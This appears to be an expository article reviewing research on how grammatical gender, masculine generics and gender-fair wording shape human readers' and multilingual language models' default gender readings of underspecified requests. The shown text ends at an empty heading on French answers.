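# How Grammatical Gender Affects the Way Multilingual AI Models Read Underspecified Requests

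## Grammatical gender and the requests that leave gender open

Grammatical gender sorts a language's nouns into classes and requires articles, adjectives or verbs to agree with them. German, French, Polish and Hindi have masculine and feminine classes, which roughly correspond to men and women in nouns for people. Someone writing to an AI model in one of these languages therefore often has to choose a masculine or feminine word for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, and the model often has to do the same in its answer. By convention, the masculine is the neutral choice. English speakers face this choice much less often, so requests that look equivalent in two languages can give a model different information.

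The English request "Write a short story about a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender. The story can leave it open for a sentence or two, but a "he" or "she" tends to appear eventually, unless the model uses "they" or writes around the pronoun. A German speaker has to choose a gendered noun before the story begins. "Schreib eine Kurzgeschichte über einen Arzt" has a masculine noun and article, while "über eine Ärztin" has feminine ones. By convention, a German speaker would write *einen Arzt* either with no particular doctor in mind or to ask for a story about a man. The Turkish request, "Bir doktor hakkında kısa bir hikâye yaz", is as open as the English one, and the story can leave the doctor's gender open throughout. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she", as *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) points out. In *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of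 gender stereotypes in 30 languages, *dedi* stands for both "he said" and "she said". A first name or a word like *kız* ("girl") would settle the doctor's gender, but a Turkish writer can do without either.

### Agreement, role nouns and the masculine generic

Linguists identify grammatical gender by its effect on other words. Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, quote a 1958 definition of genders as classes of nouns "reflected in the behavior of associated words". Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, illustrates this with three Russian sentences about something that lay on a table. The verb is *ležal* for a magazine (*žurnal*), *ležala* for a book (*kniga*) and *ležalo* for a letter (*pis'mo*). A noun's own form doesn't prove its gender. *Djadja*, "uncle", has an ending that seems feminine, but the words around it take masculine forms. A language can also have separate words for "boy" and "girl"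 without having a gender system, as Kanuri, spoken in Nigeria, does.

The class is mostly arbitrary for things but usually not for people. *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* gives the example of a table, which is masculine in German (*der Tisch*) and feminine in French (*la table*). A role noun is a noun for a person by occupation or activity, such as "doctor" or "student", and in German and French its gender generally follows that of the person. *FairTranslate* (2025), a data set for testing English-French translation, lists the other French words that change with the noun's gender: the article (*un* or *une*), adjectives, and compound verb forms such as *il est venu* and *elle est venue* ("he came", "she came").

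A noun's grammatical gender sometimes differs from the gender of the person it refers to. French *la personne* is feminine even when the person is a man, and *l'individu* is masculine even when the individual is a woman. German *das Mädchen*, "the girl", is neuter. According to *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019), words that depend on such a noun tend to match its grammatical gender when they are close to it, but may match the person's gender when they are further away. A second sentence about the girl can therefore begin with either *es* ("it") or *sie* ("she"). *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) relied on this mismatch, using the word for "person" in image prompts meant not to hint at a man or a woman, although the word is grammatically feminine in the gendered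 languages tested.

The ambiguity arises because a masculine role noun can refer specifically to men or, as a masculine generic, to a mixed group or a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant. German *Bürger*, for example, can mean "citizens" or "male citizens". *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) notes that Spanish speakers use the masculine for a group of ten women and one man. According to Gygax and colleagues, German grammarians began to promote the generic use of masculine nouns only at the start of the twentieth century, and French writers quite commonly named both sexes until the seventeenth century, as in *les auteurs et autrices*. Even when a masculine noun is meant generically, people often read it as male, according to earlier experiments reported in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research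 for LLMs* (2025).

Gender-fair language is wording meant to include all genders. It may use a neutral noun, a paired form such as *Studentin oder Student*, or a sign inside the word, such as the German asterisk in *Student\*in*. Friedrich and colleagues count four German counterparts of the English word "doctor": the feminine *Doktorin*, the masculine *Doktor*, the generic *Doktor* and the starred *Doktor\*in*. The masculine and generic forms are spelled the same, so a model that receives *Doktor* must rely on context to determine whether the user meant a man.

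### Languages that gender person nouns, pronouns or neither

For requests about people, what matters is where a language marks gender.

| Where gender shows | Example | "a doctor" | "he said" / "she said" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person nouns and pronouns | German | *ein Arzt* / *eine Ärztin* | *sagte er* / *sagte sie* |
| Pronouns only | English | *a doctor* | *he said* / *she said* |
| Neither | Turkish | *bir doktor* | *dedi* |

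French, Spanish, Italian and Arabic are in the same group as German, and Finnish is in the same group as Turkish because its pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she". *Can Gender-Fair Language Reduce Gender Stereotyping and Discrimination?* uses the same three groups, which it calls grammatical gender languages, natural gender languages and genderless languages.

Real languages don't fit these categories neatly. Gygax and colleagues use five groups, because Norwegian and Dutch sort their nouns into genders but use the same form for men and women in most words for people, while Basque has only a few traces of gender. In a story about a doctor, Norwegian and Dutch therefore leave the doctor's gender open much like English does. Knowing that a language has grammatical gender is not enough to determine whether a user must choose between a male and a female doctor.

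Whether English has grammatical gender is disputed. Corbett counts a pronoun's dependence on its noun ("the girl ... she") as agreement, which makes English a gender language, though a typologically unusual one. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), a data set of children's stories written by AI models, lists English among languages without grammatical gender, alongside Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Friedrich and colleagues, who follow the GramBank database, class English and Japanese, but not Korean or Chinese, as languages with gendered pronouns. These definitions affect results, because an average over "genderless" languages means something different if it includes English, where most stories need a "he" or "she". For requests to AI models, the narrower definition, which counts only gender marked on articles, adjectives or verbs, is more useful. It separates languages in which users have to choose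 a gender when they word the request from those in which only the answer needs one.

This issue extends beyond a few European languages. In Corbett's sample of 256 languages, somewhat more than half have no gender system, 50 have two genders and 26 have three. Some of the most widely spoken languages have grammatical gender, including Hindi, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

### Underspecified requests and default readings

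An underspecified request leaves open something that the answer has to settle. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, for cases where software developers leave essential requirements out of their instructions to a model, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". The broader definition also covers a request for a story about a doctor that doesn't give the doctor's gender. The gender may not be essential to anyone, but the model still has to write about a particular person.

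A default reading is the interpretation a model acts on when the request leaves something open. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarizes work by Herlihy and colleagues, who found that chat models may also respond to underspecified queries by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification. But few users would want to be asked whether the doctor in their story should be a man, and in practice a model asked for a short story writes one.

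Default readings can be unstable. Yang and colleagues gave models instructions that omitted some of 60 plausible requirements, for tasks such as travel advice and product descriptions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost perfectly. But success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between sets of instructions as success on stated ones, and large drops after a model update were almost twice as common. These tasks are only loosely related to grammatical gender, but if gender defaults behave similarly, a figure measured on one model with one wording may not hold for the next version.

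A masculine default is a tendency to assume male gender or use masculine forms when gender is unspecified. It can apply to a person the request mentions, a person the answer introduces, the user, or the assistant when it refers to itself.

Sitaram and colleagues studied how a model refers to people whom the request already mentions. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize invented meeting transcripts. In one, a man, a woman and a third person whose gender is not readily identifiable discuss the launch of a soap brand. The researchers scored gender mistakes separately from gender assumptions. A gender mistake is a misreading of a gender the text gives, such as using "he" for a woman. A gender assumption is the use of a gendered form for someone whose gender the text does not give, so only this error concerns underspecification.

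The doctor in the short story is different because the model invents the character, so there is no correct gender for it to get wrong. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, the newest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, for story openings in English about people in 106 occupations, with 75 stories per occupation from each model. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five. The prompt asked for the character's full name, and the researchers inferred gender from that name, so the models had little room to leave it open. With more room, some models do leave it open. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study by Gillespie, which found that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided gendering the subject of an ambiguous story. Avoiding gender is harder in a German story because the word for the doctor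 is already masculine or feminine.

Grammar can also mark the user's gender. In an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design*, the English sentence "I vacuumed the entire house" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but a Polish speaker has to write *odkurzyłem* if a man or *odkurzyłam* if a woman. If the user's message contains no such form, the model still cannot ask "Have you tried restarting it?" in the ordinary Polish past tense without choosing between the masculine *próbowałeś* and the feminine *próbowałaś*.

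The same endings apply when the assistant speaks of itself. In Polish, an assistant reporting that it has done something must write *zrobiłem* (masculine) or *zrobiłam* (feminine), and if it is ready, it must call itself *gotowy* or *gotowa*. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (Dawidek, 2026) argues that a model has no stable grammatical "I" and often mirrors the user's forms or shifts between genders. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a menstrual health chatbot writing Urdu in Latin letters referred to itself with *karungi*, the feminine form of "I will do", though its designers had given it no gendered persona. The subject of the conversations may have contributed to this.

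### A masculine form without a man

Grammatical gender can also remove an ambiguity that English has. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too small", English grammar allows "it" to be either object, and the reader knows from experience that it must be the suitcase. In French the trophy is masculine (*le trophée*) and the suitcase feminine (*la valise*), so *il* can only be the trophy and *elle* only the suitcase. A translator therefore has to work out which object is meant to choose the pronoun, but the French reader can tell from the pronoun itself. According to *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, in January 2020 both Google Translate and DeepL wrote *il* whether the sentence ended in "small" or "large", which is right only for "large". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports a wider pattern, in which translation systems of the period were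 more likely to make an object masculine by mistake than feminine.

The word *il* is masculine when used for a suitcase, but it doesn't refer to a man. A masculine form used for a person may not imply a man either. For example, a model that advises a German user to see *einen Arzt* (a doctor, in the masculine form) may imply nothing about the doctor's gender. If a story request contains *einen Arzt* and the model writes about a Dr. Thomas Weber, it has acted on a male reading, though one story cannot show whether the noun prompted it.

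Stereotypes about occupations are a separate influence, and they don't require a gendered noun. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, to write a love story in English about a nurse. By default, the model made the nurse a woman. Even when the opening already contained the words "nurse and his partner", it sometimes changed the story to make the nurse female. English grammar played no part in this feminine default.

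A model can write mostly about women and still follow stereotypes about which jobs are more male. Women predominated overall in Chen and colleagues' stories, but when the researchers ranked the occupations by the share of men in the stories, the order for all ten models was closer to people's ratings of how male each job seems than to the actual US workforce. The overall default gender can also change while the grammar stays the same. GPT-2 XL, a much older model, gave 82% of its English stories a male protagonist.

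To isolate the effect of a form, researchers use a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in only one feature, here usually a gendered ending. The within-language effect is the change in output when only the gendered wording changes, as when a starred form replaces *einen Arzt*. Turkish *doktor* has no gendered ending to change, so it has no such pair. A cross-language gap is the difference in output between matched requests in two languages, and it may come from grammar, stereotypes or the texts a model learned from. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), a study of stories that models wrote in Urdu, male protagonists outnumbered female ones almost four to one, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found in English. But the requests in the two studies were not matched. Chen and colleagues prompted with occupations, while the Urdu study used story titles, which can themselves suggest a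 man or a woman.

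## How people read masculine generics

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether readers take masculine generics to include women, starting with the English pronouns "he" and "his". *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others* (Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues, 2009) describes a 1984 experiment in which Hyde asked American schoolchildren and college students to write a story about a character referred to as "he" in the instructions. One opening began "When a kid goes to school, he often feels excited". Only 21% of the college students' stories and 7% of the younger children's had a female character, although 84% of the college students knew the rule that "his" can refer to anyone.

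However, a story task gives people time to think. Redl, Eerland and Sanders (2018) point out in *The processing of the Dutch masculine generic zijn 'his' across stereotype contexts* that a male character is the safe choice. A boy fits the instructions whether "he" means a boy or anyone, while a girl fits only if it means anyone. Some participants may have written about a boy for that reason, without picturing one when they read the pronoun.

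### Judging whether one sentence can follow another

Later experiments turned to role nouns and quicker tasks. In the best known, *There is no generic masculine in French and German* (2008), Pascal Gygax and colleagues showed university students pairs of sentences in English, French or German. The first sentence introduced a group by a role noun, and the second mentioned some women or some men in that group. *Can grammar be sexist?* (Jarrett, 2008) reproduces a pair in which "The social workers were walking through the station" is followed by "Since sunny weather was forecast, several of the women weren't wearing a coat", or the same sentence with "men". The students decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first, and the researchers recorded their answers and response times.

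"Social workers" translates as *assistants sociaux* in French and *Sozialarbeiter* in German, both masculine. Someone who reads these nouns generically should accept women in the group as often and as quickly as men.

To separate grammar from stereotype, the researchers chose 36 role nouns from a survey in which people had estimated the share of men in each group. Respondents rated twelve groups as mostly male (spies, engineers), twelve as mostly female (beauticians, cashiers) and twelve as balanced (neighbours, musicians). English was the control language because none of the 36 nouns marked gender in English.

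English readers followed the stereotypes. They accepted men more often among the spies and women more often among the beauticians, and treated both alike when the noun was neutral. French and German readers accepted men more often whatever the stereotype, and took longer to accept women. German raters had estimated that only 11% of beauticians (*Kosmetiker*) were men. For the nouns describing mostly female groups, the estimates averaged 24% men in German and 35% in English, so if German readers had followed the stereotypes, they should have leaned toward women more than English readers did.

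Norwegian feminine role nouns have largely disappeared in recent decades, leaving one form, originally the masculine, for everyone. Gabriel and Gygax repeated the experiment in Norwegian with students born after the change in language policy. The students followed the stereotypes for roles seen as typically male or female, but still favoured men for neutral roles. Gabriel and Gygax called this remaining bias an "aftertaste" of the old gender marking. A general habit of imagining men could also explain it, although the English readers showed no such habit with neutral nouns.

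A later pronoun can also change the reading. In *Gender representation in language and grammatical cues* (2012), Garnham, Gabriel and colleagues added a pronoun that referred back to the group. French *ils* ("they"), which is masculine, did not strengthen the male reading that the noun had already produced. German *sie* ("they") weakened that reading because it looks the same as the word for "she", even though readers don't need to think of "she" to understand the sentence.

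Telling people that the masculine is meant generically doesn't remove the bias either. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings* (Hetjens and Hartmann, 2024) cites a German version of the task in which participants still favoured men after Körner and colleagues gave them this explanation. With the starred form, participants favoured women, though less strongly.

### Naming famous people

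In the continuation task, the words "the women" may make participants think about gender. Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun (2001), in *Name your favorite musician*, used a task that mentions neither women nor men. In one of their two experiments, 90 German speakers listed three celebrities in each of four fields: sport, politics, television and music. The participants believed the researchers were testing their knowledge of the media. Some read the masculine *Politiker* ("politicians"), some read the paired *Politikerinnen und Politiker*, and some read *PolitikerInnen*, where the capital I shows that the word covers both women and men. The researchers then counted the women on each list.

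People named more women when the wording was gender-fair. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium effect. But there were so few participants that the true effect could have been slight or large (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.04).

Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues, including Stahlberg and Sczesny, repeated the experiment in twelve labs in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* (2024). The 1,479 people in the close replication named an average of 2.5 women out of a possible twelve after the masculine, 3.6 after the paired form and 5.5 after the capital I. The overall difference between the masculine and the two alternatives was 0.84 standard deviations. The difference was in the same direction in every lab, ranging from 0.49 to 1.58.

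The researchers also added writers and actors to the list of celebrities, and tested two more wordings, the gender star and a neutral control along the lines of "three persons in the domain of politics". Across all 2,697 participants, each of the other wordings led people to name more women than the masculine did.

| Wording | Example | Women named, relative to the masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *Politiker* | 1.00 |
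| Neutral | "persons in the domain of politics" | 1.19 |
| Paired | *Politikerinnen und Politiker* | 1.41 |
| Starred | *Politiker\*innen* | 1.56 |
| Capital I | *PolitikerInnen* | 2.04 |

The neutral wording is needed to interpret the result, because comparing only *Politiker* with *PolitikerInnen* can't show whether the masculine makes people think of men or the capital I makes them think of women. People named few women even after the neutral wording, so most of the difference came from the gender-fair forms. The masculine lowered the number a little further, partly because some people took it literally. Of those who read the masculine, 12% named no women, and most participants with all-male lists said they had understood the instructions as asking for men. The capital I caused the opposite misunderstanding, and 8% of those who read it named only women. When Brohmer and colleagues excluded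 the 127 people who had taken either form literally, the masculine no longer differed significantly from the neutral wording, but people still named more women after all three gender-fair forms than after either of those.

On average, participants thought men were more present in the media than women in every field except singing, where they saw a balance. Controlling for these beliefs barely changed the advantage of the gender-fair forms. Brohmer and colleagues also did not find that the advantage depended on political orientation, but they had planned the sample size around the main effect, so they could have missed a modest difference.

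*Name Your Favorite Musician*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one other replication of the 2001 study and counts both as successful. Related tasks have given similar results. *In German all professors are male* (2022) cites work by Heise, whose participants chose male names for a story's characters more often when the story used masculine nouns. In a French experiment by Brauer and Landry, people asked to name possible prime ministers named nearly three times as many women when the question used *candidat/candidate* instead of *candidat*.

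### Eye-tracking and reading speed

Naming people and judging sentences require a decision, but eye-tracking measures reading itself by recording where people look and for how long. If a masculine word has led readers to expect a man, they should look longer at a woman's name.

Redl, Eerland and Sanders tested this with the Dutch pronoun *zijn*, "his", which Dutch speakers commonly use after *iedereen*, "everyone". One item began *Iedereen was zijn tanden aan het poetsen* ("Everyone was brushing his teeth"). The next sentence said that Daphne, or Robert, was also getting ready for bed. Other items described stereotypically female activities, such as yoga, or stereotypically male ones, such as practising football tricks. The 82 participants did not spend longer on women's names in any context. They did slow down when a man's name followed a stereotypically female activity, so the method could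 detect at least some violations of gender expectations.

Redl, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun*, repeated the experiment with 120 participants, mostly new activities and different continuations. This time women's names slowed male readers, but only after neutral activities. When another 80 people judged the same sentences instead of just reading them, no male bias appeared.

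An effect found in only one group of readers and one type of sentence is weak evidence, especially after a null result, but this one fits an older pattern. Redl and Frank's team cite Henley and Abueg's meta-analysis of 19 English studies, most of them about pronouns, in which women tended to read masculine generics more generically than men did. Henley and Abueg suggest that girls have to learn early that masculine words can include them, while boys never have to work this out.

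The Dutch results also don't carry over directly to nouns such as *Arzt*. *Zijn* follows a word that explicitly includes everyone, and it is part of the sentence's object, where it attracts little attention. Dutch speakers even use masculine pronouns for things such as bicycles. Researchers using several methods, including eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity, have found a male bias in how people read role nouns in German, French and Norwegian.

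In Polish, past-tense verbs addressed to "you" have endings that mark the gender of the person addressed. In *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, Szuba, Redl and de Hoop (2022) had 88 Polish speakers read short stories addressed to "you", such as one about moving to Norway for half a year. Participants read at their own pace while a computer timed them. Some saw a masculine verb, as in *Gdy już sprawdziłeś dojazd na lotnisko* ("Once you had checked the transport to the airport"), while others saw the feminine *sprawdziłaś* or a verbal noun that doesn't mark the reader's gender.

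The researchers expected people to read a verb in the other gender more slowly than the ungendered form. Instead, participants read both equally fast and read verbs in their own gender faster, so it is unclear whether the wrong gender slows readers down or the right one speeds them up. Either way, masculine verbs were harder for women than for men, although Polish convention allows the masculine, but not the feminine, for a reader of unknown gender. Women had about as much difficulty with masculine verbs as men had with feminine ones. A woman reading *sprawdziłeś* knows that the story's "you" refers to her, so the result may only mean that the form fitted her less well, not that she pictured a man.

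Such a mismatch can affect test performance as well as reading speed. In a Hebrew experiment by Kricheli-Katz and Regev, which Szuba and colleagues describe, both men and women did worse on a mathematics test when its questions addressed them in the other gender.

### Neutral wording and job advertisements

Wording without masculine endings can still favour a male reading, so the endings are not its only source. *Neutral is not fair enough* (Spinelli, Chevrot and Varnet, 2023) tested 22 French nouns that have the same form for women and men. All began with a vowel, so the article shortened to *l'* and did not show gender either. Students read a sentence such as *L'élève commençait à réviser* ("The pupil was starting to revise"), then judged a second sentence that began with *il* ("he") or *elle* ("she"). The neutral wording did not fully remove the advantage of *il*. In a second experiment,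 contracted forms such as *un·e enfant*, which show both genders of the article, gave more balanced results.

Spinelli and colleagues chose nouns without strong stereotypes, but the estimated share of men still ranged from 46% to 60%, so a slight stereotype may explain part of the bias. The pronouns may also contribute. By convention, *il* can refer to a pupil of unknown gender but *elle* cannot, which again makes the masculine the safer choice. Other French studies found that neutral wording worked well. When Tibblin and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in a group, every gender-fair form they tried, neutral or double, gave an average between 49% and 50%. They also found that the direction of the answer scale affected the results, which is a weakness of such estimates.

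Hetjens and Hartmann looked for an effect outside the laboratory, using data from the German recruitment website StepStone on 256,934 job listings from 2020 to 2022, with about 48 million views by registered users. Most job titles used a masculine noun followed by *(m/w/d)*, for "male, female, diverse". Titles with an explicit feminine ending generally attracted a larger share of women.

The differences were modest. Based on the researchers' statistical model, women made up about 37% of viewers for construction and crafts advertisements that used a masculine title with *(m/w/d)*. The share was about 42% for titles like *Lehrer\*in* ("teacher"), where a sign separates the noun from the feminine ending, and 39% for titles like *Lehrer\**, which has the asterisk but no ending. The type of work mattered far more. For masculine titles in health care, the estimated share of women was about 77%.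 Among nursing advertisements, the neutral *Pflegekraft* ("nursing staff member") attracted a smaller share of women than forms with a feminine ending, which is consistent with the finding that neutral wording has less effect than explicit wording.

These figures do not prove that masculine job titles caused fewer women to click. Employers choose the wording, and may prefer a feminine title such as *Sekretärin* ("secretary") for a job they expect a woman to take. StepStone used an algorithm to guess the gender of users who had not stated it. Women may also have reacted to what a starred title suggests about the company rather than about the person it wants to hire.

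In a slide presentation, Storme (2026) cites a French study of teenagers by Chatard and colleagues as evidence that girls feel less suited to a job when its title is masculine. According to Gygax and colleagues, boys in the study also felt more capable when the title was gender-fair. If so, the wording affected confidence, but a feeling of exclusion among girls can't fully explain the effect.

### Disputes over the size and cause of the effect

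Trutkowski and Weiß, whose objections Hetjens and Hartmann discuss, reject the usual explanation of the continuation task. They think readers hesitate over "the women" because the expression clashes grammatically with the masculine noun before it. If so, the delay is weak evidence of whom readers imagine. The objection is plausible for that task, but the wording also changes the answers in the naming task, which contains no such clash.

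Trutkowski and Weiß also argue that the associations a noun evokes are "subjective, private" and irrelevant to its meaning. Whether they are irrelevant depends on what counts as meaning. Even if *Politiker* means "politicians of any gender", people name fewer women after reading it than after reading *Politikerinnen und Politiker*, and that difference matters in practice.

Another objection is that laboratory tasks exaggerate the bias because participants have time to reflect, may guess the purpose of the study, and are often students who know the public debate. The Dutch experiments tested the effect of reflection directly, and the task that called for more conscious thought showed less bias than eye-tracking did. Brohmer and colleagues also looked beyond students and found the effect in two broader panels, with average ages of about 48 and 54. The size of the effect in daily life remains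 uncertain, because a doubling of the women on a list of celebrities can't be compared directly with a difference of a few percentage points in the audience of a job advertisement.

The effects of stereotypes are harder to separate from those of grammar. In the continuation task, the masculine form overrode stereotypes in French and German. But Irmen and Roßberg measured reading times in German and found that after a masculine noun with a female stereotype, readers were equally prepared for women and for men. Grammar may therefore dominate when people judge a sentence, while stereotypes may have more influence as they read it.

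The frequency of the feminine form also matters. If speakers often use it, choosing the masculine suggests that the people are men. In Dutch, *bewoonster* ("female resident") is almost half as common as the masculine *bewoner*, but *kijkster* ("female viewer") is only about a thousandth as common as *kijker*. Redl et al. (2018) argue that such differences make it risky to generalize from a few dozen nouns to a whole language.

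*The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian* reports an experiment in which readers accepted a continuation about men 79% of the time after a masculine noun, and one about women 68% of the time. The gap was widest for stereotypically male nouns with an established feminine counterpart, where readers accepted continuations about men 90% of the time and about women 30% of the time. For stereotypically male nouns without such a counterpart, they accepted continuations about women more often than those about men. The effect of a masculine noun thus depends partly on whether the writer could have used an established feminine one.

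People can also assume that someone is a man without any grammatical cue. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns* reviews research that found a male bias for neutral English expressions such as "the applicant" and for the genderless pronouns of Finnish and Turkish. But in *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces*, a study of 645 people in six countries, participants imagined the face of a generic "person" more as a woman than as a man. This male bias may occur only in tasks that use language.

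The best-established of these findings is that German speakers think of more women after gender-fair wording than after the masculine. *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?*, a 2025 literature review, calls the broader evidence of a male bias "rather clear" but notes that gender-fair forms only partly reduced it in some studies. It is less certain how much the masculine itself adds to an existing tendency to think of men, because few of the experiments included a neutral wording.

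### What this predicts for systems trained on text

One explanation of the human bias, given in *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures*, is that readers learn to associate masculine forms more strongly with men because these forms always refer to men and only sometimes to women. A language model learns from texts with the same imbalance. Schmitz and colleagues, cited by Hetjens and Hartmann, compared the contexts in which German role nouns appear. Masculine nouns appeared in very similar contexts whether the writer meant men or people in general, while the contexts of feminine nouns differed from both.

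If models learn these patterns, a masculine role noun should lead to more men in their output than a paired or starred form, with neutral wording somewhere in between. The difference should be larger for nouns with a common feminine counterpart. The capital I should produce the most women, since only that letter distinguishes *PolitikerInnen* from the ordinary feminine plural. German *sie* might weaken a male reading in models too, because it means both "they" and "she" in their training texts. The human results don't clearly predict whether a masculine noun will override a female stereotype. Researchers have since adapted the continuation task to test models.

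A model could match all of these results without reading as people do. Even with human participants, Brohmer and colleagues could not tell from the naming task whether gender-fair wording brought women to mind automatically or made participants think they ought to include some. A model that writes about a Dr. Thomas Weber after *einen Arzt* may have learned that German authors who introduce a character with these words usually mean a man. If so, its choice would accurately reflect German usage and would not require misreading a generic noun. A model might also reproduce the published results because its training data included descriptions of these experiments.

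## How language models read and repeat masculine nouns

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the request and what it has already written. A masculine noun in the request can therefore influence the whole answer, and each masculine word in the answer makes further masculine words more likely.

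Suppose a German user asks how to recognize a good doctor, using the masculine *einen guten Arzt*. The model may begin its answer with *Ein guter Arzt hört zu* ("A good doctor listens") and continue with *er* ("he"), because it has copied the noun from the question and German grammar then requires *guter* and *er*. These words are masculine, but by convention the advice applies to any doctor. If the user instead asks for a story about *einen Arzt*, the same steps produce a character referred to as *er* from the second sentence on. Such a character is usually a man in the stories a model learned from, so a name like Thomas becomes more likely than Sabine. If the model chooses Thomas, it is no longer just copying a masculine form but treating the doctor as a man.

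Simply repeating a user's masculine noun can be ordinary German, but reading it as male specifies a gender that the user may have left open. The two are easy to confuse because both fill an answer with masculine words.

### Agreement and repetition

Models handle German gender agreement well. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) gave seven models sentences such as *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet* ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends") and compared the probabilities of four pronouns. The models almost always gave the highest probability to *er* after a masculine noun and *sie* after a feminine one. This doesn't show that they interpreted the masculine *der Tierarzt* as a man, because German writers also use *er* after it when they mean a vet of any gender.

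The other two pronouns, *xier* and *en*, were coined recently to be gender-neutral. The models almost never chose either one, even after a starred noun such as *Tierarzt\*in*, unless an earlier sentence had used it for the same person.

Models can also repeat a recent pronoun even when it doesn't agree with the noun. When Mewes and colleagues inserted a sentence about a second person with a different pronoun, accuracy fell sharply, and most of the errors repeated that person's pronoun. In the three models of the kind that chatbots use, these repetitions made up 57% to 75% of errors after one inserted sentence and 70% to 85% after five, even though the noun just before the gap still showed the right gender. Average accuracy was 67% for *er* and 63% for *sie*, which is not a significant difference, so the models weren't simply defaulting to the masculine.

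### "Men", "women" or "people" as the next word

*Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, by Marion Bartl and colleagues, adapts the continuation task for human readers to test models. The researchers took 44 pairs of sentences from a French experiment, translated them into English and German, and left a gap in each sentence. The first gap is for a group of people, and the second is for "men", "women" or "people". In one pair, athletes are waiting on some steps, and the second sentence begins "It was obvious that some of the", followed by the gap.

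The researchers gave each model the text up to the second gap and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the three words, rather than asking it to judge whether the sentences fitted together. If a word had several tokens, they used the probability of the first. For English, they filled the first gap with 34 sets of nouns such as *sportsmen*, *sportswomen* and *athletes*. Combining these nouns with the sentence pairs and the three words for the second gap produced 13,464 combinations.

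The researchers tested six English models, the largest being Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. After a masculine or feminine noun, Qwen2.5's most likely word was the matching one, "men" or "women". After a feminine noun, "people" was 21% less likely than "men", even though "people", unlike "men", can refer to a group of sportswomen. After a neutral noun such as *athletes*, "people" was the most likely word, but "men" was about three times as likely as "women". In a singular version of the test, the most likely pronoun after a neutral noun was "he", and "they" was only about an eighth as likely. The other English models showed similar patterns, except for one that had received extra training on gender-neutral text.

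The word *athletes* has no masculine ending, so grammatical gender can't explain the threefold difference. Stereotypes may contribute, because Bartl and colleagues chose nouns that had both a masculine and a feminine counterpart, such as *fencers* for *swordsmen* and *swordswomen*, rather than nouns that were free of stereotypes. "Some of the men" may also be a more common phrase than "some of the women", whatever group the preceding text mentions.

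For German, the researchers used ten role nouns in eight forms. The forms for "vets" are the masculine *Tierärzte*, the feminine *Tierärztinnen*, the two joined by *und* in either order, and four that mark both genders inside the word: *TierärztInnen*, *Tierärzt:innen*, *Tierärzt\*innen* and *Tierärzt\_innen*. In Leo Mistral 7B, the only German model they tested, *Männer* ("men") was more likely than *Frauen* ("women") or *Personen* ("persons") after every form.

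This included the feminine, so the result can't simply mean that the model read the nouns as male. *Tierärztinnen* are female vets, so a next sentence about men either refers to the group incorrectly or introduces new people. *Männer* may also be more likely than *Frauen* after *einige* ("some") in general, and the statistics fit such a preference. In German, the choice among the three final words accounted for about 33% of the variation in probability, and the match between the first noun and the final word accounted for only 5%. For Qwen2.5 in English, the figures were 3% and 19%.

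The differences between the eight forms are therefore more informative than the overall preference for *Männer*. All the gender-fair forms made both *Frauen* and *Personen* more likely than the masculine did, which is consistent with the human experiments. But the forms ranked differently. People named the most women after the capital I form, while in the model the starred form raised the probability of *Frauen* more than any other form except the plain feminine. Bartl and colleagues point out that the capital I, colon and underscore forms contain the same *-innen*, so the ending alone doesn't explain the star's advantage. They didn't include a neutral German noun, so their results can't show whether neutral wording falls between the masculine and the gender-fair forms, as it did for people.

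In a second experiment, the models continued the second sentence themselves. Three annotators labelled 630 English completions, of which 63% referred back to the group in the first sentence. In those, the gender nearly always matched the noun. One author labelled all 160 German completions without an independent check, and the paper calls this part a pilot. The 100 German completions that referred back to the group were mostly masculine after masculine nouns, mostly feminine after feminine nouns and generally neutral after gender-fair ones. After a paired form, the model tended to write another paired form.

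The preference for *Männer* was much weaker in the second experiment, possibly because the model mostly repeated the noun phrase, as Bartl and colleagues suggest. A model that continues with *einige Tierärztinnen* doesn't have to choose between *Männer* and *Frauen*. The first experiment prevented such copying by allowing only three words, none of which had appeared before. Chatbot users get free text, so the second result is closer to what they would see, but it comes from a small sample and a small model.

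### Masculine generics in French answers

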